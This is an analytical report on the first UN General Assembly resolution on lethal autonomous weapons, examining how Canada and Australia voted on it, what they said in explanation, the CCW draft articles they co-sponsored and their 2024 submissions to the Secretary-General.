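# Canada, Australia and the first UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons

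## What Resolution 78/241 says and where it came from

On 22 December 2023 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Canada and Australia were among the 152 states that voted for it.

It is hard to infer a policy from those two votes, because governments with opposite aims supported the same text. Kiribati, a co-sponsor, had called a few weeks earlier for an express ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on systems that target people, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom's monitor of UN disarmament debates (WILPF (2023)). The United States also supported the resolution, but its delegate told the committee (UN General Assembly (2023)) that the time was not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument,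 the UN's term for a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. The text had to leave the main dispute open to suit both governments. What Canada and Australia agreed to therefore depends on the details of the text and on how it compares with a statement both had endorsed a year earlier.

### The weapons and the trouble with defining them

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and apply force to targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. A person still decides to switch the weapon on. *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, explains that this person does not decide the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

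Loitering munitions illustrate the difference. These small uncrewed aircraft carry a warhead and circle an area until there is something to strike. Suppose a crew sends one against enemy air defences, having chosen the area and loaded the radar signatures it should look for. If it detects a matching signal and dives at the source without anyone approving the strike, it has acted as an autonomous weapon, because the crew did not know which radar it would hit or when. If an operator watches a video feed and approves the target first, the same aircraft falls outside the definition. *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) names Israel as a developer of loitering munitions and Türkiye as an exporter. Both countries abstained on the resolution.

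States have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, partly because it would determine which weapons a future rule covers. Stop Killer Robots acknowledges that some weapons with autonomous functions have existed for decades, though militaries have generally limited what they target and where and how long they operate. A broad definition would include systems that automatically shoot down rockets fired at a tank, while a narrow one might cover only machines that no army yet has. Defining the weapons by their use of artificial intelligence would not settle the matter, since an autonomous weapon can work without it. Defining them by "human control" would not settle it either, because states may not agree on what the term means. In the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), 70 states conceded that they might understand terms such as human judgement, control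 and involvement differently.

The official text of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), uses "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in its title and in its request for a report, but mostly "autonomous weapons systems" in its preamble. It defines neither term. Iran gave the lack of a clear definition as its first reason for abstaining.

### Two forums

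Until 2023, states had dealt with these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Talks there began in May 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all the parties, does the detailed work. It met for ten days in March and May 2023 (Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, 2023).

The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can stop a proposal that every other government accepts. Human Rights Watch blames the consensus rule for the lack of results and accuses a handful of military powers of using it repeatedly to block treaty negotiations. The CCW group had still produced eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019, and, by the American count, more than 15 national proposals in two years. On 17 November 2023 the parties also gave the group up to 20 days of meetings over the following two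 years to work out, again by consensus, possible "elements of an instrument". They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

Some states defend working by consensus. The American delegate called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum" because soldiers, lawyers and engineers take part alongside diplomats. Russia argued that all the key states working on the technology participate, and that the GGE balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. A treaty that the main producers refuse to join would leave most of the relevant weapons unregulated.

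In the General Assembly in New York, by contrast, all 193 member states have a vote and a majority is enough. States outside the CCW can take part. WILPF lists four of them, Haiti, Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati and Vanuatu, among the speakers on autonomous weapons in October 2023, some for the first time. On disarmament, though, the Assembly can only make recommendations, so a state that votes for a resolution takes on no legal duty to carry it out.

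The Assembly can, however, start or finish a treaty process without consensus. In 2013 three states blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the Assembly then adopted the text by vote. Ten years later Cuba was still complaining of "a premature vote" on that treaty, at the same meeting where the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, voted on autonomous weapons. Governments that want discussion of autonomous weapons to stay in Geneva therefore have reason to watch even a mild Assembly resolution.

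### The text

Resolution 78/241 is less than two pages long. Nine preambular paragraphs give the background, and four operative paragraphs set out what the Assembly stresses, requests or decides.

The preamble begins by affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, naming the UN Charter, international humanitarian law (IHL) and international human rights law. IHL, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. Agreement that IHL applies leaves open whether new rules are needed, and the Assembly did not decide that question. Russia, which voted against the resolution, also holds that IHL applies in full, and concludes that it does not need updating. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also starts from IHL but argues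 that new rules are necessary because, without a specific agreement, states can differ over how the general rules apply to these weapons.

The Assembly then stated that new technologies "hold great promise for the advancement of human welfare" and could in certain circumstances help to protect civilians. It also raised serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns about military applications of artificial intelligence and autonomy. A separate paragraph covers risks to international stability: a possible arms race, a lower threshold for starting conflicts, and the spread of autonomous weapons, including to non-state armed groups.

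The resolution mentions the GGE twice. In the preamble, the Assembly welcomed the group's "ongoing and valuable work" and underlined "the significant progress" made there. No delegation asked for a separate vote on that paragraph or on the one about the promise of new technology. Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, records separate votes on all the others. In operative paragraph 1, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the challenges and concerns "in particular through" the group, and to keep improving understanding of the issues.

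The phrase "in particular" gives Geneva priority but does not exclude other forums, and delegations read the balance differently. Russia thought the resolution was clearly intended to move the subject to the United Nations and so undermine the GGE. The United States expected the Secretary-General's report to help the GGE, and declared that it did not support any parallel process. On the wording alone, the American reading is more natural, because the Assembly directed further work on the problem only to the GGE. Russia's worry makes more sense given what the resolution's remaining paragraphs started.

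In operative paragraph 2, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on ways to address the concerns these weapons raise and on "the role of humans in the use of force". It also asked him to submit a substantive report reflecting the full range of views, with the submissions in an annex. His report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), appeared that July.

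Operative paragraph 3 extended the invitation to international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. These groups had lower standing, as the Assembly asked only that their views be included in the annex, in the original language. Operative paragraph 4 gave the subject its own item on the provisional agenda for the session beginning in September 2024, under which states could propose a further resolution.

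Resolution 78/241 does not open negotiations or call for a treaty. It does not prohibit or suspend any weapon, require human control over the use of force, or set a date for new rules. Even Stop Killer Robots, which wanted all of these measures and had every reason to present the resolution as strong, told governments before the vote that the text did not explicitly call for negotiations. Afterwards, in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), it called the adoption a step forward but conceded that the text "does not go far enough to call for negotiations". For a government that voted yes, the immediate consequences were a request for its views and another debate in New York.

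### From the joint statement to Austria's draft

Canada and Australia had already joined the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which Austria read out in the First Committee on 21 October 2022 on behalf of 70 states. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea also joined, along with Costa Rica, Mexico and the Philippines.

The 70 states said views in Geneva were converging on what diplomats call the two-track approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL and regulate the rest. They emphasised "the necessity for human beings to exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement" when using weapons, and wanted humans to remain accountable for decisions on the use of force. They also recognised the importance of developing a framework for these weapons, "including through internationally agreed rules and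 limits".

This is firmer than anything in Resolution 78/241, but parts of it are also vague. The states wanted regulation "where appropriate and necessary", and "internationally agreed rules" could mean a treaty or voluntary commitments. Their examples of suitable measures began with principles and good practices. A government opposed to a treaty could therefore sign without contradicting itself.

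The resolution repeats much of the language of the 2022 joint statement. The sentence on human welfare and the protection of civilians is almost identical, and the five kinds of concern appear in the same order. The Assembly added human rights law and the paragraph on arms races and proliferation. It left out the two-track approach, the emphasis on human control and the mention of internationally agreed rules and limits. The resolution therefore covers more risks than the joint statement but includes less about how to address them.

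Meanwhile, pressure for a treaty was growing. In February 2023, a conference in Costa Rica ended with more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states calling for urgent negotiations. In July, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a 2026 deadline for a treaty in his New Agenda for Peace (Human Rights Watch, 2023). On 5 October, he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for specific prohibitions and restrictions, and urged world leaders to open negotiations on a binding instrument and conclude them by 2026 (ICRC, 2023).

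Austria submitted its draft resolution, A/C.1/78/L.56, six days later, without the 2026 deadline. The Assembly only recognised the Secretary-General's "efforts" under the New Agenda for Peace and, in another paragraph, the ICRC's contribution to international discussions. When Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, they still insisted that negotiations "must begin now" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

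Austria's text also seems to have become milder before the vote, though the evidence is indirect. Around the time of states' first consultation, held in Geneva on 20 September 2023, Stop Killer Robots announced in *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity to #VoteAgainstTheMachine* (2023) that the Secretary-General would have to seek views on the "risks" of autonomous weapons and submit a report "on the way forward". The adopted text refers instead to "challenges and concerns" and requires the report to reflect the range of views. The Secretary-General can therefore simply record the disagreement, where the earlier wording might have been expected to produce a recommendation.

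That looks like softening, and the campaign later confirmed that consultations in Geneva and New York had shaped the text. But the stronger wording comes from the campaign's summaries, not an earlier draft. Its representative Catherine Connolly still wrote of a report "on the way forward" in WILPF's monitor of 14 October, three days after Austria submitted the draft. The UN normally marks a draft as revised if its sponsors rewrite it after submission, and L.56 has no such mark. Any softening therefore probably happened before 11 October, and some of the apparent change may only reflect what the campaign hoped the text would say.

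Neither Canada nor Australia co-sponsored the resolution. The UN General Assembly report on the First Committee's work lists 43 sponsors, 27 at submission and 16 that joined later. None of the seven governments that had submitted their own draft articles to the GGE in March 2023, including Canada and Australia, is on the list. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, all US allies, sponsored the resolution, as did New Zealand, so alliance with the United States does not explain why Canada and Australia did not. A preference for the proposal they had already submitted in Geneva fits the pattern better, though their absence from the list does not prove this.

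Canada and Australia's absence from the list of sponsors also does not show reluctance about the resolution itself, since most of the states that voted yes were not sponsors either. Staying off the list had the advantage of leaving both countries free to make an explanation of vote, a short statement in which a delegation sets out why it voted as it did and how it understands the text. Sponsors may not make one under the Assembly's rules, which the chair read out in the UN General Assembly (2023) record of 27 October.

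## How the two countries voted and what they said

Canada and Australia voted for Austria's draft in both the First Committee and the full General Assembly. The committee approved it on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. In the committee, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained (United Nations, *First Committee, 28th meeting*, 2023).

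Yes votes fell from 164 in committee to 152 in December, mostly because of absences. Thirteen states that had voted yes in committee, among them Belize, Malawi, Samoa and Timor-Leste, did not vote in December, according to the UN General Assembly's roll call. Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention. Three states that had not voted in committee, the Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, voted yes. Niger moved from no to abstention, and no state switched from yes to no.

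The date probably explains the absences. The Assembly dealt with most of the First Committee's texts on 4 December but postponed six because of their effect on the budget, as the United Nations reported that day. The budget committee then examined the six together, which would need just over $1 million in total, according to the United Nations' *Speakers Urge Efficient Financial Management, Avoiding Duplicate Processes* (2023). The Assembly took them up on the afternoon of Friday 22 December, three days before Christmas. It voted on five, and all five received between 8 and 12 fewer yes votes than in committee, based on the totals in the United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023). By contrast, most texts that went to a vote on 4 December gained support. The resolution on cluster munitions, for instance, rose from 139 yes votes to 148.

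### Votes on single paragraphs

Before voting on the whole draft, the committee voted separately on eleven of its thirteen paragraphs. This procedure lets a government support a resolution while formally objecting to part of it. Canada and Australia voted yes on all eleven. The Assembly also held separate votes in December and kept every paragraph.

| Paragraph | Subject | Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Assembly (yes–no–abstain) |
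|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble 1 | International law applies | 148–1–12 | 139–1–12 |
| Preamble 3 | Concerns about military AI and autonomy | 151–0–11 | 139–0–12 |
| Preamble 4 | Arms race, stability, proliferation | 149–1–13 | 137–1–14 |
| Preamble 6 | Human Rights Council resolution | 148–5–8 | 137–5–9 |
| Preamble 7 | Regional and international conferences | 147–4–11 | 136–4–12 |
| Preamble 8 | Contributions of the ICRC, civil society and others | 152–0–12 | 140–0–13 |
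| Preamble 9 | The Secretary-General's New Agenda for Peace | 152–0–13 | 138–0–14 |
| Operative 1 | Urgent need to act, in particular through the GGE | 154–0–12 | 140–0–13 |
| Operative 2 | The Secretary-General's report | 150–0–16 | 139–0–14 |
| Operative 3 | Views of outside organisations | 152–3–9 | 139–3–10 |
| Operative 4 | Agenda item for the next session | 154–3–9 | 140–3–10 |

South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on operative paragraph 2, which requested a report. Its delegate argued that states should respect the integrity of the GGE's work, that the CCW parties had already made their views clear, and that the report would cost a substantial amount. Congo, Lesotho and Namibia voted the same way. In its statement, Australia also gave priority to the GGE, but it voted to request the report, as did Canada.

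Of the seven governments behind the draft articles, six voted yes on every paragraph. Poland abstained on preambular paragraphs 3, 4 and 9 and gave no reason. Paragraph 9 might have troubled a government that opposed treaty negotiations, but it could recognise Guterres's "efforts" without accepting his 2026 deadline.

The eleven yes votes show that neither country objected to any of the paragraphs strongly enough to withhold its support. They are weak evidence of enthusiasm, because around 150 states supported each paragraph and a government that intends to back a text has little reason to contest individual paragraphs.

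### Australia's explanation of vote

Australia's delegate, Ms. Carr, spoke after the vote. She began by saying that the text "could have benefited from certain modifications", but did not name any. The rest of her statement was about what should happen next and where.

Carr called the CCW the most appropriate forum because it brings together states with diverse security interests and draws on many kinds of expert. Governments on every side of the vote agreed. Russia and India voted no in defence of the CCW, and China, Israel and Türkiye abstained but also called it the right place for the subject. They disagreed with Australia about how the Assembly's involvement would affect the CCW's work in Geneva. China expected new discussions in New York to harm the existing process, and India complained of duplicated effort. Carr thought the Secretary-General's report could give the GGE "additional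 impetus" by drawing in a wider range of views, including those of civil society. She wanted the report to be balanced, to include the views of all member states, and to look pragmatically for progress in the CCW that could achieve consensus.

Carr said that the time was "not yet right" to negotiate a new legally binding instrument, and that states must first clarify how existing IHL applies to these weapons. Her position is more open to a treaty than Russia's, which rejects any such instrument. There is a case for clarifying the law first, because negotiators who disagree about what it already requires will struggle to agree on what a treaty should add. But Carr gave no date, and no test for deciding when the law was clear enough. If states clarify the law in the CCW, a single state can delay both that work and the treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still contained only provisional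 agreement in December 2025.

Two other countries that voted yes gave less flattering explanations for the slow pace, without naming Australia. Egypt blamed states that believed they could keep absolute dominance in the technology and therefore resisted legal limits on it. Brazil, which had chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, said more mildly that states hoping to develop such weapons would prefer to understand their possibilities before committing to restrictive rules.

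Carr said that Australia had engaged constructively with every proposal in the GGE, including those for binding instruments. But she called the draft articles the best vehicle for progress in the CCW because they set out in detail how IHL applies. She also opposed "parallel processes that would be detrimental to our collective efforts in the CCW framework". Read strictly, her words leave room for a parallel process that does not harm the CCW, but she did not indicate what one would look like.

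Finally, she hoped that the CCW parties would agree a strong mandate for the GGE later that month. The mandate they adopted suited Australia's order of work because it did not authorise states to negotiate a legal instrument, as the advocacy group Article 36 pointed out in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* (2025).

### What Australia shared with its partners

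The American delegate had spoken before the vote and made nearly all the same points. The United States saw room to refine the text, wanted a balanced report aimed at progress by consensus, and called the draft articles "the best vehicle". It held that clarifying IHL had to come before any treaty negotiations. Some of the phrasing is close enough to suggest that the two delegations had consulted each other. They spoke separately, however, and the American rejection of a parallel process was broader.

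Japan and Poland agreed with Australia about the forum but did not say that it was too early to negotiate a treaty. Japan called the GGE the most appropriate place for "international rule-making" and hoped that the Secretary-General's report would provide new inputs for it. It described the draft articles as "one of the best foundations" for further work, a more modest claim than calling them the best vehicle. Poland did not mention the articles. It mainly wanted the resolution to tie the subject to the GGE, and was satisfied with how the text did so. Türkiye, which abstained, said that amendments had strengthened the draft's emphasis on the CCW, so some of the wording that reassured Poland may have come from the consultations.

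South Korea wanted the GGE to remain the "central and unique forum" and warned against an arbitrary deadline. Its delegate also thanked "Australia and the other sponsors" for preparing the draft, but "Australia" is a mistake for "Austria", either in the speech or in the transcript. The committee's Secretary named Austria as the submitting state, and Japan credited Austria's leadership. Australia also explained its vote, which sponsors are not allowed to do. At the same meeting, the chair interrupted the German delegate for appearing to explain Germany's vote on a draft it had sponsored.

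### No explanation from Canada

Canada gave no explanation of vote on the draft resolution in the First Committee. None appears in the United Nations record of the meeting or among the 17 listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023). Of the seven governments that proposed the draft articles, only Canada and the United Kingdom are missing from that list. Both sources cover the committee stage, so they do not rule out a Canadian statement in the plenary on 22 December.

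Canada did explain its position that session on radiological weapons and on two Russian drafts about weapons in outer space. Australia spoke for itself, Canada and New Zealand on a Russian draft about information security. But Carr spoke only for Australia on autonomous weapons, so her reasons cannot be taken as Canada's. The Canadian government may have agreed with her and seen no need to repeat the points, or it may equally have preferred not to oppose treaty negotiations in public, and the committee's documents do not show which.

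On 3 January 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that countries that had approved the resolution should promote negotiations on a treaty to ban and regulate lethal autonomous weapons. Australia could reply that, on the day of the committee vote, it had ruled this out for the time being. Canada had made no such reservation in the committee and gave its reasons in writing only in 2024.

### The draft articles

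However, Canada had joined Australia in proposing a detailed text in Geneva that March. The version dated 13 March, the GGE on LAWS's *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), names six governments: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By November the American and Japanese delegates counted Poland as a seventh. Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were also among the sponsors when the group resubmitted the articles in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

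The seven articles cover weapons that can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force on their own once an operator has switched them on. The sponsors adopted this definition only for the draft.

The prohibitions in Article 1 start with weapons that IHL already forbids because they by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. To keep such systems from being built, the article prohibits designing a system to target civilians or spread terror among them, to carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible.

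The word "invariably" means that this ban does not cover a weapon that would cause excessive harm in most settings but not all, although other articles would still restrict its use. Kiribati wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but the draft does not do so because enemy combatants are lawful targets under IHL.

Under the second half of article 1, states may develop autonomous weapons only if their effects can be anticipated and controlled as far as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of use. To that end, states should test the systems rigorously, review their legality, and consider limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Suggested safeguards include self-destruct mechanisms, steps to correct unintended bias in the software, and measures against automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine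 too readily.

Articles 2 to 5 apply the rules on attacks to the people who use the weapons. Combatants must rely on autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. Commanders must intend to strike military objectives, or to deny the enemy access to a location that is itself a military objective, and the weapon must be reliable enough for the task. They must not authorise its use if they judge the expected civilian harm excessive. They also need to assess feasible precautions, such as changing the time or place of the operation, giving warnings or monitoring the weapon. Under Article 5, using an autonomous weapon may itself count as a precaution if it would put civilians at less risk than the alternatives.

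Under the draft articles, the crew of a loitering munition sent to hunt for air defence radars could still launch it without knowing which radar it would hit, and no article requires a person to approve the final strike. Before launch, the commander would have to consider who might be in the search area during the flight, how reliably the munition recognises a radar, and how much danger a strike would pose to people nearby. A shorter flight, a smaller area or a self-destruct mechanism might reduce the risk.

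Article 6 deals with accountability. States should deploy these weapons only within a responsible chain of human command, under domestic law that lets them hold their personnel to account, and with procedures for reporting and investigating possible violations. They should also provide understandable controls, training and rules of engagement.

The draft articles use "must" mostly for duties that the sponsors derive from existing law, and "should" for testing, legal reviews and the accountability measures. Under Article 7, they "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". If every CCW party endorsed them, states would have an agreed reading of the law and a list of good practices, but no new duty.

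The draft follows the two-track approach that Canada and Australia had endorsed in 2022, prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest. But the sponsors themselves say that IHL already forbids states to use the weapons it would prohibit. Any value it has comes from the detail it adds to existing law. For example, existing law does not spell out how a commander should weigh the reliability of a target-recognition system, and article 4 at least makes that part of the assessment.

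### The treaty proposal it competed with

In its explanation of vote, Argentina recalled that it and other countries had proposed a legally binding additional protocol to the CCW, containing both prohibitions and regulations. The draft articles had the same broad structure but differed in legal force. A protocol binds the states that join it and can forbid conduct that existing law allows, whereas under article 7 the draft articles can do neither.

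Supporters of the draft articles could argue that a shared interpretation is useful even if it isn't binding, and that military powers that would refuse a treaty might accept it. The ICRC was less satisfied with non-binding guidance. After the GGE's May 2023 session, the ICRC (2023) said that the group's non-binding structure of prohibitions and limitations could form the basis for new international rules, but that more specific and practical regulations were needed. The ICRC was commenting on the group's outcome and not on the draft articles, which are more detailed, but its point about binding force applies to both.

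Pakistan also used its explanation of vote to call for a new protocol, to be developed in the GGE. Like Argentina, it wanted a treaty made inside the CCW. Australia's preference for Geneva therefore did not require it to put off treaty negotiations, and Carr gave separate reasons for the delay.

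## What each country told the Secretary-General in 2024

On 1 February 2024 the UN's disarmament office wrote to every member and observer state to collect the views that Resolution 78/241 had asked for. Canada and Australia both replied on 24 May, a day before the cut-off for the printed report. Canada had not explained its vote in the First Committee, so its reply was its first written explanation of why it had supported the resolution. Australia had already given its reasons, and its reply discussed the law in more detail.

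### How the Secretary-General reported the replies

The Secretary-General's report (A/79/88) is 179 pages long, but his own text fills only about 15. Most of the rest is replies from 42 member states, the State of Palestine, the European Union, two groups of states, the ICRC and civil society organisations. Russia and India, which had voted against the resolution in committee, replied, as did China and Israel, which had abstained. Of the seven governments behind the draft articles, only Poland has no entry of its own.

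The summary groups the replies by subject and does not name the state behind each opinion. It attributes positions to "many States" or "several States", or introduces them with "the view was expressed", so readers cannot tell how many governments held them. Some passages are still recognisable. The summary includes Canada's suggestion that the GGE take Resolution 78/241 "into full account" and, almost word for word, Australia's opinion that states need a shared understanding of existing law before they pursue a new legal instrument.

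In his conclusions, António Guterres called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and said international law should ban them. He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. He also urged the CCW parties to fulfil the GGE's mandate as soon as possible and encouraged the Assembly to keep considering the subject, perhaps through informal consultations.

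Australia had asked in its explanation of vote for a balanced report aimed at progress by consensus in the CCW. The summary largely fits that description, because it covers both the opinion that existing law is sufficient and the calls for a treaty. The conclusions fit it less well, because Guterres recommended a treaty that several governments that replied, including Australia, did not want to negotiate. The Assembly had asked him for the range of views, not a recommendation, but the resolution did not prevent him from adding one.

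The best source for numbers is *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. It counted 58 submissions from states, groups of states and bodies such as the European Union, including some missing from the printed annex, such as Brazil's. Of these, 47 favoured some form of prohibition or regulation, 36 supported a standard of human control, and 35 clearly supported negotiating a treaty. Twenty-seven considered the CCW the preferable or an appropriate forum.

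The figure of 47 counts submissions, so a country can appear more than once. Costa Rica, for instance, sent its own reply and joined two group submissions. At least 12 of the 47 favoured limits of some kind without clearly backing negotiations, so the figure does not measure support for a treaty either.

Automated Decision Research classed neither Canada nor Australia as a supporter of a treaty. It said that Australia "does not currently support" negotiations and that Canada "has not yet declared support" for them, a distinction that their replies to the Secretary-General justify.

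### Canada's reply

Canada opposes what it calls fully autonomous weapons systems, meaning those without appropriate human involvement. One reason it gave is that such systems would make it hard to trace who was responsible for a decision. Canada's original submission, *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is clearer on this than the annex, where the UN's editors turned Canada's objection to the systems themselves into a warning about removing people from them.

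Canada understands "involvement" to encompass both human judgment and human control, which can differ. A commander exercises judgment by choosing a weapon and a search area before launch, whereas control may also require the ability to call the weapon off. Canada's sentence could mean that a weapon needs both, or only that the word covers both. Canada is firmer elsewhere in its reply, where it says that weapons that could operate without "a degree of human control and accountability" would not comply with IHL.

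Canada's opposition is less demanding than it sounds, because the weapons it opposes are already unlawful by its own definition. Which weapons those are depends on what counts as appropriate human involvement. For example, the crew of a loitering munition that hunts for air defence radars chooses the area and the type of target but does not approve the strike. If those choices are enough, Canada has no objection to this use of the munition; otherwise, it is a fully autonomous weapon and Canada opposes it. Canada did not settle what counts as appropriate involvement, and proposed that states seek consensus on it as their next step.

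Canada treated predictability similarly. It wrote that armed forces must be able to reasonably anticipate what a weapon will do, and that autonomous functions should be trustworthy enough to keep unpredictability "sufficiently low". It did not specify how low that was, and noted that states interpret the idea differently.

On a treaty, Canada accepted that a legally binding instrument was one of the options. But it found it "unclear at this stage" what gaps in the present framework such an instrument would fill, and therefore what a treaty might contain. In the meantime, it would support principles that commanded a broad consensus, and listed four:

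- IHL prohibits any weapon in this area that states cannot use in compliance with it.
- Weapons must keep an appropriate level of human involvement in order to comply.
- States should update their policies, doctrines and procedures so that they use new technology lawfully.
- They should exchange information voluntarily on their legal reviews of new weapons.

A government could accept the whole list without giving up any weapon it now considers lawful. Canada already regards the prohibition and the need for human involvement as part of existing law, and the remaining items leave the details to each state.

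Canada's list of four principles also omits what it called "a primary concern", the risk that developers will build biases into a weapon's autonomous functions, intentionally or not. The list was not meant to be exhaustive, and the draft articles Canada co-sponsored do include suggested steps to correct unintended bias. Canada thought the resolution should have gone further on algorithmic bias. It also feared that fully autonomous weapons might conflict with the UN's women, peace and security agenda. It passed on concerns that Indigenous and civil society groups had raised during a dialogue on its feminist foreign policy, including harm to women and children in conflict zones and worsening inequalities of power.

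Canada also misstated the support for the resolution. It gave the date of adoption as 22 December 2023 and welcomed the support of "163 other States", but that number matches the committee vote. The UN General Assembly recorded 151 other states voting with Canada in the final vote.

That slip is harmless, but another affects the meaning of the text. Canada quoted the resolution as highlighting the GGE as the "central and unique forum" for issues concerning LAWS. The phrase is not in the adopted text, which calls for action "in particular through" the GGE and so leaves room for other forums. South Korea had used the phrase in its explanation of vote, and Canadian officials may have confused the speech with the resolution or worked from an earlier draft. The phrase is closer to the position of Russia, which called the GGE the "only and best forum" when explaining why it would vote no, according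 to the United Nations record of the committee vote.

Canada also said the resolution reinforced the two-track approach, which appears in the 2022 joint statement but not in the resolution. Both mistakes make the resolution look closer than it is to the position of the governments behind the draft articles. The mistakes are good evidence of how Canada understood its vote five months later, but not of what it had voted for.

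### Australia's reply

The annex to the Secretary-General's report contains only an outline of Australia's reply, with a link to the full submission on the disarmament office's website. The headings cover IHL, legal reviews, human control, ethics, accountability, cybersecurity, proliferation and unintended bias. Australia also included a section on using technology to support compliance with IHL, and acknowledged in its introduction that autonomous weapons may have benefits. Automated Decision Research quotes the full submission on the most disputed points.

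Australia preferred to omit the word "lethal" because autonomous weapons "may have a range of effects, including non-lethal" ones, that IHL regulates. Austria, which led the campaign for the resolution, gave a similar reason for dropping the word, that IHL protects civilians against injury as well as death. China wanted to keep it, arguing that discussing all autonomous weapons would complicate the issue and cause delay. On scope, Australia was closer to Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, than to some of the states that shared its preference for Geneva.

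Australia was further from Austria on human control. It wrote that IHL does not expressly require human control over weapons and that it does not support proposals for such a standard. It is hard to dispute that the treaties contain no express requirement, but one can also follow from other rules. Brazil found an implicit requirement in the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity, and Canada also thought that complying with IHL implied a degree of human involvement.

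Under Australia's position, people remain responsible, since the draft articles it co-sponsored place duties on commanders. But Australia objects to making control of the weapon a separate legal test. A state could reasonably worry that this test would rule out fast defensive systems, such as those that intercept rockets, even if they met every other rule.

Australia put particular effort into Article 36 reviews, which check whether new weapons are lawful. Its armed forces held expert meetings in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024 on how to review autonomous weapons. Experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States attended the second, according to the meeting's report, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2024). Canada is not on that list, but a month after the meeting it recommended exchanging information on such reviews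 and said that it conducts them for all new weapons. Australia also submitted a paper on the meetings to the GGE, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

The Secretary-General's summary includes some limits of these reviews. No provision governs how a state should carry one out, and no state has to publish the result. Unpredictable weapons are also harder to review. Lawyers can examine how a conventional bomb behaves in a few standard conditions, but an autonomous weapon's choice of target depends on what its sensors detect when it is used. Better methods, like those discussed in Sydney, would help with this problem, but they would not settle a disagreement between two states about what the law requires, since each state reviews its own weapons under its own interpretation of the law.

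Australia repeated its First Committee position that the GGE should first "build shared understanding of how existing law applies", with no parallel process to negotiate binding rules. It also described two initiatives on the responsible military use of AI as complementary efforts: a series of international meetings that began in the Netherlands in 2023 and a political declaration led by the United States. Human Rights Watch (2024) objected in June that measures short of new international law "provide no restraint". That is true of legal restraint, but governments sometimes change their practice under voluntary commitments.

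### Where the replies differ

| Question | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons? | Opposes "fully autonomous" systems, which lack appropriate human involvement | Would drop "lethal", because IHL also covers non-lethal effects |
| Does IHL require human control? | Yes, to a degree, by implication | Not expressly; opposes a separate standard |
| Article 36 reviews | Reviews all new weapons; favours voluntary exchanges | Convened expert meetings in 2023 and 2024 |
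| Forum | The GGE, without ruling out others | The GGE, with no parallel process to negotiate binding rules |
| Treaty | An option, but its purpose is unclear | Not until states share an understanding of existing law |

The Stockholm-based peace research institute SIPRI found in *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) that the multilateral debate can falsely appear to be a simple choice for or against negotiating a treaty, because states weigh many considerations that rarely come up in it. For example, neither Canada nor Australia wanted to start negotiations in 2024, but they left different openings for changing their minds.

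Canada asked what gaps a treaty would fill, and anyone could in principle satisfy it with a persuasive answer. Australia set a condition that depends on other governments, including some that want no new rules and can block consensus in the GGE.

### The instruction of 2019

Canada had once seemed much surer that the world needed a ban. In a mandate letter released on 13 December 2019, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, that one of his priorities was to work with other countries towards a ban on developing and using "fully autonomous weapons systems". Mandate letters are public instructions to ministers and do not have the force of law.

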